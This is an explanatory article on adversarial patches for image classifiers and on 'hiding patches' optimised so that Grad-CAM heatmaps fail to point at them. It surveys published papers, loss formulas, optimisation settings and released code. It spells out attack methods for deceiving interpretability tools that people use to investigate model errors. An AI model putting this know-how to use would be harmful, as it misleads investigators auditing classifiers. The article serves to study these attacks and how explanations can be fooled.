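# Adversarial patches that fool an image classifier and its Grad-CAM explanation

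## What are adversarial patches and Grad-CAM heatmaps?

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image, filled with pixels that an attacker has optimised to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) draws a heatmap over an image to mark the regions that raised the score of a given answer. People who build or check classifiers use these heatmaps to find out why a model went wrong. For example, if a classifier labels a photo of a French bulldog "soccer ball", they can draw the heatmap for "soccer ball" and see which parts of the image it highlights.

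An ordinary patch is optimised only to change the prediction. The heatmap usually highlights the patch, which makes the attack easy to spot. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2019) showed that an attacker can avoid this by optimising the patch both to change the prediction and to keep the heatmap off the patch (“hiding patches” for short).

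### From pixels to class scores

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks. VGG19 is a good running example because most of the experiments with hiding patches use a variant of it. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the network, which takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels and chooses among the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

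A convolutional layer slides small filters (3×3 in VGG19) across its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map. Each number, called an activation, measures how strongly the filter responded around that position. Between some of the layers, the network shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block. VGG19 does this four times before its last convolutional layer, so the side length falls from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and then 14. That last layer produces 512 feature maps (also called channels) of 14×14 cells each. These maps are coarse but keep the spatial layout of the image, so the top-left cell corresponds to the top-left corner of the image.

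After one more round of shrinking, three fully connected layers combine the values from every position and channel into 1,000 logits, or class scores, one per category. A logit can be any real number, and a final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The fully connected layers discard the spatial layout, so Grad-CAM takes its map from the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues, who devised Grad-CAM, found that earlier convolutional layers give progressively worse maps.

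It is tempting to think of a cell in the 14×14 grid as a summary of the 16×16 block of pixels under it. It isn't. The area of input pixels that can affect a unit is its receptive field, and it is usually much larger than that. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

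Here $k_l$ is the filter width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of cells its filter moves at each step. For the last convolutional layer of VGG19, the sum is 252 pixels, which is wider than the image. A cell near the middle of the grid can therefore respond to a pixel in any corner.

Some of the pixels a unit can respond to affect it much more than others, because central pixels reach it by many routes through the network and pixels at the edge by very few. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved for simplified networks that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian (a bell curve), and they found nearly the same shape in experiments with more realistic networks. So a cell mostly reflects the pixels beneath it, but distant pixels also affect it slightly.

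### The patch

Before patches, most attacks on classifiers changed every pixel a little. The attacker picks a small limit, such as 8/255 of the brightness range, and searches for the most damaging change that moves no pixel by more than that. The result looks like the original photo to a person. In a patch attack, the attacker can change only a small region but can put anything there. A person can see the patch but may take it for a sticker.

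*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the attack in this form. Earlier attacks included spectacle frames that fooled face recognition, but an attacker had to make those for one particular face. Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that would work in any scene, and in their best-known demonstration they printed one as a sticker. When they placed it on a table, a classifier's label for a photo of the tabletop changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

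In symbols, let $x$ be the original image and $z$ the patch, which for convenience has the same size as $x$. Let $m$ be a mask that equals 1 at the patch's location and 0 everywhere else. The attacked image is

$$\tilde{x} = x \odot (1 - m) + z \odot m$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the first term leaves the photo as it was. Inside, the photo drops out and only $z$ remains.

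What remains is to choose $z$. The attacker names a target category $t$, the wrong class that the classifier should output, and minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\ell_{ce}(\tilde{x}; t) = -\log p_t(\tilde{x})$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the classifier gives to $t$. If the classifier thinks "soccer ball" has one chance in a thousand, the loss is about 6.9; at 99% it is about 0.01. The attacker starts from random pixels, computes how the loss would change with each of them, nudges them all in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Subramanya and colleagues ran 750 such rounds for each image in their main experiment. A hiding patch needs one more term in this loss, to hold the heatmap down at the patch's location.

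In that main experiment, every image gets its own patch at a fixed place. Brown and colleagues instead averaged the loss over many images and over random positions, sizes and rotations. This produces a universal patch, which works on many images, including unseen ones, but is harder to make and needs more area.

Brown and colleagues suspect that a small patch can override the rest of the picture because of how people set up classification. A photo may contain several things but has only one correct label, so the network has to learn to pick out the most conspicuous item, and optimisation can produce something far more conspicuous than any real object. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits one of their controls, in which an ordinary picture of a toaster worked much less well than the patch.

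### Grad-CAM, step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give a good example of what the heatmaps are for. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, but it was only 82% accurate at test time. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training photos, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added photos of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%.

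The calculation starts with a choice of class $c$. Write $y^c$ for its logit and $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of the last convolutional layer. For every one of these activations Grad-CAM takes the gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, which measures how fast the logit would rise if that activation rose a little. It then averages the gradients over all $Z$ cells of the channel ($Z = 196$ for a 14×14 map):

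$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The result is one weight per channel. A positive weight means that, on average over the grid, increasing that channel's feature raises the score of class $c$.

Next, Grad-CAM adds up the channels with these weights and replaces any negative total with zero:

$$G^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

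Selvaraju and colleagues set negative cells to zero because they wanted only the features that count in favour of the class, and reasoned that these cells probably belong to some other category in the picture. When they left this step out, the maps sometimes also highlighted other things and located objects less well.

A small example, with made-up numbers, shows all of this at once. Take a map of 2×2 cells and two channels.

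| Cell | Channel 1: activation | Channel 1: gradient | Channel 2: activation | Channel 2: gradient | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradients of channel 1 average (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.5, and those of channel 2 average −0.25. The top-left cell therefore gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 0 = 2. The bottom-left cell gets 0.5 × 0 − 0.25 × 4 = −1, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. Most of the heatmap is in the top left.

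Channel 1 had a gradient of 0.8 in the top-left cell and 0.4 in the other three, but Grad-CAM used their average, 0.5, for all four. This averaging loses no information if the network averages each final feature map and computes its logits as weighted sums of those averages, because the gradient is then the same in every cell. In that case, Grad-CAM reduces (up to a constant) to an older method called class activation mapping. VGG19 has three fully connected layers between its final feature maps and its logits, so the gradients can differ from cell to cell, and averaging discards those differences. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) later centred its criticism on this loss.

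Finally, software stretches the small grid to the size of the photo by interpolation, which is why Grad-CAM heatmaps look like soft blobs, and overlays it on the photo in colour. The code that Subramanya and colleagues released also rescales each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The hottest spot therefore always gets the full colour, however weak the original values were, so the colours show where the map is concentrated but not how strong it is.

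### A heatmap belongs to one class

Grad-CAM computes each heatmap from the gradients of one class's logit, so the same image can have a different heatmap for each class. For example, if another class had average weights of −0.25 for channel 1 and 0.5 for channel 2, the same activations from the table would give cell values of 0, 0.5, 2 and 0.5, and the hot spot would move from the top left to the bottom left.

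Selvaraju and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise, based on a photo of a dog and a cat with a faint perturbation added. The network classified the photo as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999, and gave the dog's and the cat's categories probabilities below one in a quadrillion. The heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still landed on the dog and the cat. This supports their claim for two classes that the network no longer predicted, but it doesn't show an investigator which part of the image led to "airliner".

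In the patch attack, Subramanya and colleagues draw the heatmap for the target category, the wrong class that the model now predicts. For the bulldog, that class is "soccer ball". When the attacker has no target and only wants to prevent the correct prediction, they use the map for whichever class the model ranks highest. Their paper also includes some attacks that faintly perturb the whole image. For these they draw the map for the original class, so the results measure something different from the patch results.

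### Measuring how much of the heatmap is on the patch

To put a number on "the heatmap stays off the patch", Subramanya and colleagues use the energy ratio, the share of the heatmap's total value that falls inside the patch. Divide the map by its sum, so that it adds up to 1, and add up the part under the mask:

$$\text{energy ratio} = \frac{\sum_{ij} m_{ij}\, G^t_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} G^t_{ij}}$$

with the mask scaled down to the heatmap's grid. A value of 0 means that none of the heatmap touches the patch, and a value of 1 means that all of it does. If the patch covered the top-left cell of the table, the ratio would be 2/3, or about 67%.

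The neutral value is well above zero because the patch takes up part of the image. The standard patch in these experiments is 64×64 pixels in a 224×224 image, or 8.2% of the area. It covers the same share of the cells, 4×4 out of 14×14. A perfectly uniform heatmap would therefore score 8.2%, and a higher score means that the patch gets more than its share by area. This baseline is calculated from the patch's size, not measured on clean photos. Heatmaps tend to gather on objects, so an empty corner with no patch in it could easily score lower.

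### What the attacker can do

The usual setting is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. The optimisation method above requires this. It assumes a lot of access, and attackers using ordinary patches can sometimes do without it. Brown and colleagues trained patches on four networks and had some success using them on a fifth that was not used in training, although fooling an unfamiliar model reliably took a much larger patch.

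Otherwise, the attacker can change only the pixels inside the patch, which must stay within the normal range of image values. The patch usually goes in a corner so that it doesn't cover the main object. The attacker can't alter the model or the Grad-CAM code, whereas some other attacks on heatmaps change the model's weights. Subramanya and colleagues chose these limits so that it would be clear where a correct heatmap should point. When a faint perturbation covers a whole image, nobody can say where that is. But when a 64×64-pixel patch is the only difference between a right answer and a wrong one, they argue, the cause of the error must lie inside the patch, and a reliable heatmap should show it there.

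## Does the heatmap move onto the patch or away from it?

With an ordinary patch, the heatmap usually moves onto the patch, even though the attacker's loss contains only a misclassification term. An attacker can add a heatmap term to keep the heatmap off the patch or draw it on. Researchers have built and measured hiding patches, which keep the heatmap off themselves, but there seems to be no published attack that trains a patch to attract Grad-CAM.

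### How strongly ordinary patches attract the heatmap

Subramanya and colleagues measured ordinary patches as a baseline for their hiding patches. The table gives the average energy ratios. A uniform heatmap would have a ratio of 8.2%.

| Network | Attack | Target accuracy | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN | Targeted, 50,000 ImageNet photos | 99.98% | 76.26% |
| VGG19-BN | Non-targeted, same photos | no target | 50.87% |
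| ResNet-34 | Targeted, 5,000 ImageNet photos | 100.0% | 61.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | Targeted, 5,000 ImageNet photos | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| GAIN_ext | Targeted, PASCAL VOC photos | 94.34% | 37.90% |

VGG19-BN is VGG19 with batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations inside the network. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks with different layouts. GAIN_ext is based on VGG19, but its developers also trained it on object outlines so that its Grad-CAM maps would fit the objects better. PASCAL VOC is a photo dataset with 20 categories.

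Every ratio in the table is more than four times the uniform value. The choice of corner doesn't explain this. The patches were in the top left on VGG19-BN and in the top right on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. In another run on VGG19-BN, the patch's corner held 76.96% of the heatmap and the other top corner held 1.65%.

This is roughly what one would expect from how Grad-CAM works. The patch's pixels mostly affect the cells above them, so the most direct way to add evidence for "soccer ball" is to produce large activations there, in channels that count towards that class. This also fits Brown and colleagues' suspicion that a patch works by being more conspicuous than any real object.

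A recent result from face recognition supports the part about large activations. Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, attacked re-identification systems, which turn photos from different cameras into lists of numbers and compare the lists to decide whether the photos show the same person. To see what the patches did inside the network, the researchers squared every activation in the last feature layer and added up the squares over all channels at each position. In the examples they show, the patch accounts for nearly all of the resulting map, but they don't measure its share. Unlike a Grad-CAM heatmap, this map uses no gradients and isn't tied to a class, so it can show that the activations at the patch are large but not which answer they support.

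The non-targeted attack on VGG19-BN has a lower ratio than the targeted one, 50.87% against 76.26%. This may be because a non-targeted attack allows any wrong class, including one that resembles the real object. In one published example, an ordinary patch caused a black grouse to be classified as a partridge. The grouse probably provides some evidence for "partridge" and therefore takes some of the heatmap, whereas a bulldog provides much less evidence for "soccer ball". Subramanya and colleagues did not test this explanation.

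The exact percentages deserve some caution because an earlier workshop paper by Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, *Towards Hiding Adversarial Examples from Network Interpretation* (2018), gives different ones, 58.39% for the targeted attack and 38.95% for the non-targeted one. Both papers use the same network, number of photos and patch size, and their attack accuracies agree to the second decimal. The researchers seem to have kept the same patches and changed how they computed the heatmaps, but neither paper explains the difference. Both sets of figures are far above 8.2%, so the direction is not in doubt.

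The heatmap also moves onto the patch in object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they find. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) found that the patch's pixels often had much higher Grad-CAM scores for "person" than the rest of the image, even though the patch made the detector miss the person. For many of these pixels, a change that lowered the detector's confidence in the object raised the Grad-CAM score. The heatmap therefore showed where the patch was, but anyone who read it as "this region helped the detector see a person" would have misunderstood the attack.

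Plain gradient maps, which measure how sensitive a class score is to each pixel, can behave differently. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) made small patches of visible noise and checked whether the 42×42 window of the image with the strongest gradients for restoring the original answer overlapped the 42×42 noise patch. It did in 0.4% of cases by one way of scoring the windows and in 0.15% by another. They concluded that the network may fail to locate the noise at all. This is compatible with the Grad-CAM results because the two maps measure different things. A gradient shows where a small further change would most affect the score, while Grad-CAM multiplies averaged gradients by the existing activations. Grad-CAM can therefore highlight a patch with very large activations even if slightly changing its pixels would barely affect the score.

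### Ordinary patches that the heatmap misses

There are also exceptions within Grad-CAM itself. Subramanya and colleagues trained universal patches on GAIN_ext for each of the 20 PASCAL VOC categories and tried them on unseen photos. The ordinary patches had an average energy ratio of about 70% across the categories, and 14 of the 20 were above 75%. The spread is enormous, though:

| Target category | Target accuracy | Energy ratio |
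|---|---|---|
| TV monitor | 100% | 98.2% |
| Cow | 100% | 94.4% |
| Boat | 98.8% | 47.7% |
| Horse | 99.9% | 16.9% |
| Potted plant | 98.7% | 1.1% |
| Bus | 92.6% | 0.0% |

The patches for "bus" and "potted plant" got less of the heatmap than an average region of the same size. The attacks still worked, and the "bus" patch made the classifier label 92.6% of the photos "bus". In their supplementary material, Subramanya and colleagues show a boat that the classifier labels "bus" when an ordinary patch is added. They note in the caption that the patch is already hidden from the heatmap, although it wasn't optimised for that, but they don't explain why.

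Someone investigating a misclassification therefore can't rule out a patch in a corner just because the heatmap is cold there, even if the attacker made no attempt to fool Grad-CAM. Similarly, a hiding patch's low energy ratio is evidence that the heatmap term worked only if an ordinary patch for the same category would have scored high. On "bus", the ordinary patch's ratio was already close to zero, and the hiding patch's was slightly higher, at 0.2%.

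The same results make the 37.90% for GAIN_ext harder to interpret. That figure comes from patches made separately for each photo, each targeting the category the network ranked lowest. If that category was often one like "bus", where the heatmap stays away from the patch anyway, the average would come out low. This is a guess, because Subramanya and colleagues don't break the figure down by category, but it is too early to conclude that GAIN_ext's special training weakens the patch's pull on the heatmap.

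### When the patch sits where the heatmap was already hot

None of the experiments described so far used Grad-CAM to place the patch. Some attacks do, which makes overlap between the patch and the heatmap much harder to interpret.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use a stand-in network that the attacker controls to compute a heatmap for the target category on a clean photo, then centre the patch on the hottest point. With 32×32-pixel patches against DenseNet-121, the attack's success rate was 99.71% at the hottest point and 29.46% at random places. If the heatmap later highlights such a patch, some of the heat may have been there before the patch was added. Showing that the patch attracts the heatmap would require comparing the same region, for the same category, with and without the patch.

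*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025), short for "invisible adversarial patch", aims to make patches that people can't see. Each patch starts as the photo's own pixels in an 84×84 window, about 14% of the image. The optimisation changes a pixel's brightness but keeps its base colour, and it penalises changes in smooth areas, where people would notice them. In a study, 28 participants detected the patches only 4.2% of the time. The patches still made each of four networks classify more than 99% of 1,000 ImageNet photos as "toaster".

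The attack uses the Grad-CAM heatmap for the correct class to place the patch, but its loss has no heatmap term. It divides the heatmap by a map of how easily a person would notice changes, and picks the window with the highest total. The patch therefore tends to land where that heatmap was already fairly hot.

Dutta and Zhang then checked where the heatmap peaked on the attacked photos. Their measure, NoPatchLoc, is the share of attacked photos whose hottest point lies outside the patch:

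| Network | Peak outside the patch |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.70% |
| VGG16 | 72.15% |
| Swin Transformer Tiny | 73.11% |
| Swin Transformer Base | 81.30% |
| Average | 70.07% |

The Swin networks are transformers, which process an image in blocks and learn which blocks to combine. Many defences depend on the idea that patches are inherently salient, and Dutta and Zhang take these numbers as evidence against it.

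A peak placed at random would miss a patch of this size about 86% of the time and land on it about 14% of the time. On all four networks, the peak lands on the patch more often than that. On ResNet-50 it does so in 46% of photos, more than three times the chance rate. Some of that excess could come from the placement and some from the patch itself, and NoPatchLoc can't separate the two.

NoPatchLoc also records only the hottest point. A heatmap with 40% of its total on the patch and a slightly higher peak on a dog's face would count as missing the patch. The definition doesn't specify which class's heatmap Dutta and Zhang drew. If it was the correct class, a peak on the dog is expected and is little evidence of what produced "toaster". So the IAP results make it plausible that near-invisible patches attract the heatmap less than garish ones do, but the percentages can't be compared with the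 energy ratios above.

### What an attacker gains from each direction

If a patch causes an error and the heatmap highlights the patch, the heatmap is correct and exposes the attack. Training the patch to attract more heat only makes the attack easier to find. The phrase "the patch controls the heatmap" can mislead because it sounds like a success for the attacker whichever way the heat moves.

Drawing the heatmap to a region deceives people only when that region did not cause the classifier's answer. An attacker could, for instance, use one region to change the answer and another to draw the heatmap. The patch could also leave the answer unchanged. A classifier might still label a bulldog correctly while the heatmap for "French bulldog" highlights a sticker in the corner, and a person checking the model would wrongly conclude that the label did not depend on the dog. Subramanya and colleagues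 did not test medical images, but they mention that this kind of deception could do harm in medicine, where doctors may want to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

The nearest thing to a patch that attracts the heatmap is an illustration by Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) in *SentiNet*, a paper about a defence that uses Grad-CAM to find patches. They saved the heatmap of a dog photo with a "toaster" patch on it; the heatmap was hot at the patch. They then optimised noise to reproduce that heatmap, using the summed differences between the current and saved heatmaps as the loss. Noise confined to the patch's region was enough to produce a heatmap that looked the same.

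Chou and colleagues show a single example in which pixels in a region produce a chosen heatmap in that same region, and they give no success rate. The loss they describe has no term for the prediction, so the example demonstrates control over the heatmap alone. When they put the noise in the top-left corner and tried to create heat in the bottom right, the heat stayed near the noise. A decoy may therefore need its own pixels where the attacker wants people to look.

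Hiding the patch from the heatmap has a much simpler use, because it misleads an investigator whenever the patch caused the error. In their workshop paper, Subramanya and colleagues imagine a pedestrian in a crowd whose T-shirt has an adversarial patch printed on the back. The patch fools a self-driving car and causes an accident. A heatmap for the car's mistake might point straight to the wearer if the patch were ordinary, but a hiding patch would make it point elsewhere, so the attacker could avoid being identified.

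The story is hypothetical, and the experiments behind it used patches pasted digitally onto photographs, not printed on shirts. The story also depends on investigators trusting the heatmap. The heatmap may not highlight a hiding patch, but anyone who looks at the photo can still see a square of strange colours. In a crowd wearing patterned clothes, they may have no reason to suspect it.

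## How is one patch optimised for both goals?

The extra term in a hiding patch's loss measures how much of the heatmap falls on the patch. Subramanya and colleagues write the joint objective as

$$\min_z \Big[\ \ell_{ce}(\tilde{x}; t) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{ij} \hat{G}^t_{ij}(\tilde{x})\, m_{ij}\ \Big]$$

$\tilde{x}$ is the photo with the patch $z$ pasted in, and $m$ marks the patch's location. The first term is the cross-entropy loss used for an ordinary targeted patch. In the second term, $\hat{G}^t$ is the Grad-CAM heatmap for the target category $t$, divided by its sum, and $\lambda$ is the term's weight.

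The sum in the second term is the energy ratio, so the attack minimises the same number that the researchers later use to judge it. As Chou and colleagues pointed out, Grad-CAM is differentiable, so an attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each patch pixel affects the heatmap.

Subramanya and colleagues don't say why they normalise the heatmap, but one good reason is that it stops the attacker from lowering the second term by making the whole heatmap fainter. Fading the whole map would not hide the patch once software rescaled the map for display. After normalisation, the term depends only on the patch's share of the heatmap, and it stays between 0 and 1 however strong a photo's activations are.

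### The sign of the heatmap term

The plus sign in front of λ is what makes this a hiding patch, since heat on the patch then raises the loss. Changing the sign or the region gives other kinds of patch:

| Term added to the cross-entropy | Where the heat moves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| +λ × share on the patch | Off the patch | Main experiments of Subramanya and colleagues |
| −λ × share on the patch | Onto the patch | Follows from the formula, apparently untested |
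| −λ × share on another region | Towards that region | One experiment by Subramanya and colleagues |

The second row would give an attracting patch, which would often gain little because ordinary patches already take most of the heatmap. The most similar tested attack, in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021), raised a model's attention in a randomly chosen region of 5×5 pixels without using a patch.

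A hiding patch's loss doesn't specify where the heat should go. The shares of heat on and off the patch add up to 1, so penalising heat on the patch is the same as rewarding heat on all the other cells equally. The loss is the same whether the heat goes to the dog, the grass or the opposite corner.

This can leave a cold area where the patch is. An investigator who knows about hiding patches could look for it, and Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge that the blue area could count as a signature of the attack. Their answer is the "uniform heatmap" variant. The patch stays in the top-left corner, but the loss now rewards heat in the top-right corner. They describe this only in words. Written out, it would presumably be

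$$\min_z \Big[\ \ell_{ce}(\tilde{x}; t) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{ij} \hat{G}^t_{ij}(\tilde{x})\, m'_{ij}\ \Big]$$

where $m'$ marks the top-right corner.

The heatmap term of this loss is lowest when all the heat is in the top-right corner, so the loss doesn't reward evenness, despite its name. In practice, the optimisation didn't get near that minimum. The corner held 1.65% of the heat with an ordinary patch and 7.57% with the new one, close to the 8.2% it would hold in a uniform map.

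Most of that rise probably came from the patch's own corner losing heat, though. Based on the published averages, the top-right corner's share of the heat outside the patch's corner rose only from about 7% to 9%. So the experiment is weak evidence that a patch can send heat to a chosen distant place. Chou and colleagues tried to heat the bottom-right corner from the top left and failed, which also suggests this is hard.

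### The optimisation loop

In the paper's description, the attacker fills the patch with random pixels and then repeats the following steps:

1. Paste the patch into the photo and run the classifier, keeping the activations of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the target category's logit with respect to those activations, and use it to draw and normalise the heatmap for the target category.
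3. Compute the total loss and its gradient with respect to every pixel value in the patch.
4. Move every value by a fixed step η in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Clip any value that has left the valid range for images.

In symbols, step 4 is

$$z^{n+1} = z^n - \eta\,\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the total loss. A 64×64-pixel patch has 12,288 values, counting three colours per pixel. The sign function discards the steepness of each slope and keeps only its direction, so all 12,288 values move by the same amount unless a slope is exactly zero. This has a useful consequence for reading the settings: doubling the whole loss changes nothing, and only the balance between the two terms matters.

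Subramanya and colleagues give these settings:

| Attack | Network | Rounds | η | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | VGG19-BN | 750 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Non-targeted | VGG19-BN | 750 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Uniform heatmap | VGG19-BN | 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.75 |
| Targeted | GAIN_ext | 750 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Universal | GAIN_ext | not stated | 0.05 | 0.09 |

They don't explain how they chose the values of λ, which range from 0.00001 to 0.75.

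The earlier workshop paper by Subramanya and colleagues gives η = 0.001 for what look like the same VGG19-BN attacks. The two numbers may describe the same step in different units. The released code works with pixels normalised by subtracting an average colour and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.226. A step of 0.005 in those units is about 0.0011 on the ordinary scale from 0 to 1. This is only a guess, because neither paper mentions it.

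### What the released code does with λ

Subramanya and colleagues published a script for the targeted attack and describe it as the implementation of their 2019 paper. The script follows the same loop but weights the two terms differently from the formula in the paper.

The script multiplies the cross-entropy by λ = 0.05, rather than the heatmap term. It also divides the patch's share of the heatmap, $s$, by 16, the number of heatmap cells under the patch. The loss is then $s/16 + 0.05\,\ell_{ce}$. Since only the balance between the terms matters, we can divide the loss by 0.05 to get $\ell_{ce} + 1.25\,s$. In the printed formula, this corresponds to λ = 1.25, which is 25 times the stated value.

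The script also drops the cross-entropy whenever the target category is already the top prediction. The heatmap term is then the whole loss, and the signed step moves the pixels by the full step size whatever that term's weight. If this pushes the target category out of first place, the cross-entropy returns in the next round. The script can stop early if the target stays on top and the patch's cells show no heat for several rounds. Otherwise it returns the patch from the last round, not the best one it found, so some attacks may fail only because the last step undid the misclassification.

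The script also starts differently. It takes its first gradient on the clean photo, then replaces the corner with a nearly uniform grey close to ImageNet's average colour instead of random pixels.

Someone who repeated the experiment using only the paper would therefore run a noticeably different attack. The script covers only the targeted attack on VGG19-BN, so it doesn't show how Subramanya and colleagues applied λ in their other experiments.

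### One step on a toy patch

A made-up example with two pixels shows why the weight matters. Both pixels, $z_1$ and $z_2$, start at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last convolutional layer has one channel with two cells, $P$ under the patch and $Q$ next to it:

$$P = 3z_1 + z_2 = 2 \qquad\qquad Q = 1 + 2z_2 = 2$$

Pixel 1 affects only the cell under the patch. Pixel 2 is near the patch's edge and affects both cells.

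The target category's logit is $P + Q = 4$, and the only other category has a fixed logit of 1.8, so the target category's probability is 90%. The target logit's gradient is 1 in both cells, so the Grad-CAM weight is 1 and the heatmap equals the two activations. Half of the heat is on the patch.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the cross-entropy | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Slope of the patch's share | +0.375 | −0.125 |
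| Total slope with λ = 0.05 | −0.281 | −0.306 |
| Total slope with λ = 1.25 | +0.169 | −0.456 |
| New value with λ = 0.05 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| New value with λ = 1.25 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

A negative slope means brightening the pixel lowers the loss. Brightening either pixel would push the classifier's output towards the target category, but brightening pixel 1 would also increase the patch's values in the Grad-CAM heatmap.

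With λ = 0.05, the cross-entropy outweighs the other loss term at both pixels, so the step is the same as for an ordinary patch. The target's probability rises from 90.0% to 90.3%, and the patch's share from 50% to 50.12%.

With λ = 1.25, pixel 1 gets darker and pixel 2 gets brighter. The two changes cancel in the logit, so the target's probability stays at 90% while the patch's share of the heat falls to 49.75%. After 100 such rounds, pixel 1 would be black and pixel 2 white. The patch's share would be 25%, and the probability would still be 90%. Further steps in the same direction would have no effect, because clipping keeps the pixels at 0 and 1.

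### How the heatmap term reaches the pixels

Grad-CAM multiplies activations by weights, so the attacker can lower a cell's heatmap value by changing either the activations $A$ or the channel weights $\alpha$. On VGG19-BN, the gradient in the optimisation loop acts only through the activations. Subramanya and colleagues don't discuss this, but it follows from the network's structure.

The script computes the heatmap from the last convolutional block, after its ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. After that point, VGG19-BN has one max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each 2×2 square, and three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. As long as the same value is the largest in each square and the same ReLU units stay on, these layers are equivalent to multiplying the activations by fixed numbers and adding constants.

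*Explaining Explanations* (2020) notes that networks with ReLUs are piecewise linear and their second derivatives are zero. Within one linear region, the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations is constant, and so are the Grad-CAM weights, which are averages of that gradient. The weights change only when the patch moves the network into another linear region, by turning a unit on or off or by changing which value is largest in a max-pooling block.

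That is slightly too strong at the boundaries between regions. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the second derivative of a ReLU doesn't exist at zero, where it can be treated as an infinitely narrow spike. The weights can therefore jump when a step crosses a boundary, which probably happens often over 750 rounds. The gradient doesn't include these jumps, so the optimiser can't aim for them and only recomputes the weights in the next round.

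Within one linear region, the slope of the patch's share $s$ with respect to an activation is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{\alpha^t_k}{S}\,(m_{ij} - s)$$

in every cell with a positive heatmap value, where $S$ is the total heat before normalisation. Under the patch, $m_{ij} = 1$, so the bracket is positive. Lowering the loss there means weakening the channels that count towards the target category and strengthening those that count against it. Everywhere else the bracket is negative and the direction reverses. The patch pixels can follow that second push only as far as the receptive fields let them affect distant cells.

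The slope is zero in cells that Grad-CAM has already set to zero, so the heatmap term stops pushing down a cell under the patch once it reaches zero. The heatmap term also gives no direction when all the heat is on the patch, because then $s = 1$, the bracket is zero under the patch, and all other cells are at zero. An attacker who started from a finished ordinary patch could get stuck there. Starting from grey or random pixels makes this less likely.

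The released code fits this account. Subramanya and colleagues set an option that keeps the weights α differentiable, so their script would include any gradient through them. On VGG19-BN that gradient should be zero, so the attack should work the same with the option off. They also left the ReLUs in place.

A plain gradient map contains no activations, so in a ReLU network its own gradient is zero and the optimiser can't use it to change the map. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) set out to change an image so that its gradient map matched a chosen picture. They replaced the ReLUs with softplus, a smooth approximation, while they optimised the image, and then tested the result on the original network. Grad-CAM was not among the six explanation methods they attacked. The patch attack doesn't need this replacement because Grad-CAM's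 heatmap contains the activations directly.

ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 are simpler still, because they average each final feature map and compute the logits with a single linear layer. If the heatmap comes from those final maps, the weights for a category are the same for every photo and every patch, so an attacker can't change them.

### Non-targeted and universal patches

In a non-targeted attack, the attacker tries to raise the cross-entropy for the original category $c$. Subramanya and colleagues use

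$$\min_z \Big[\ \max\big(0,\; M - \ell_{ce}(\tilde{x}; c)\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{ij} \hat{G}^a_{ij}(\tilde{x})\, m_{ij}\ \Big]$$

where $a$ is whichever category the classifier currently ranks first. The heatmap in the second term therefore switches to a new category whenever the top prediction changes.

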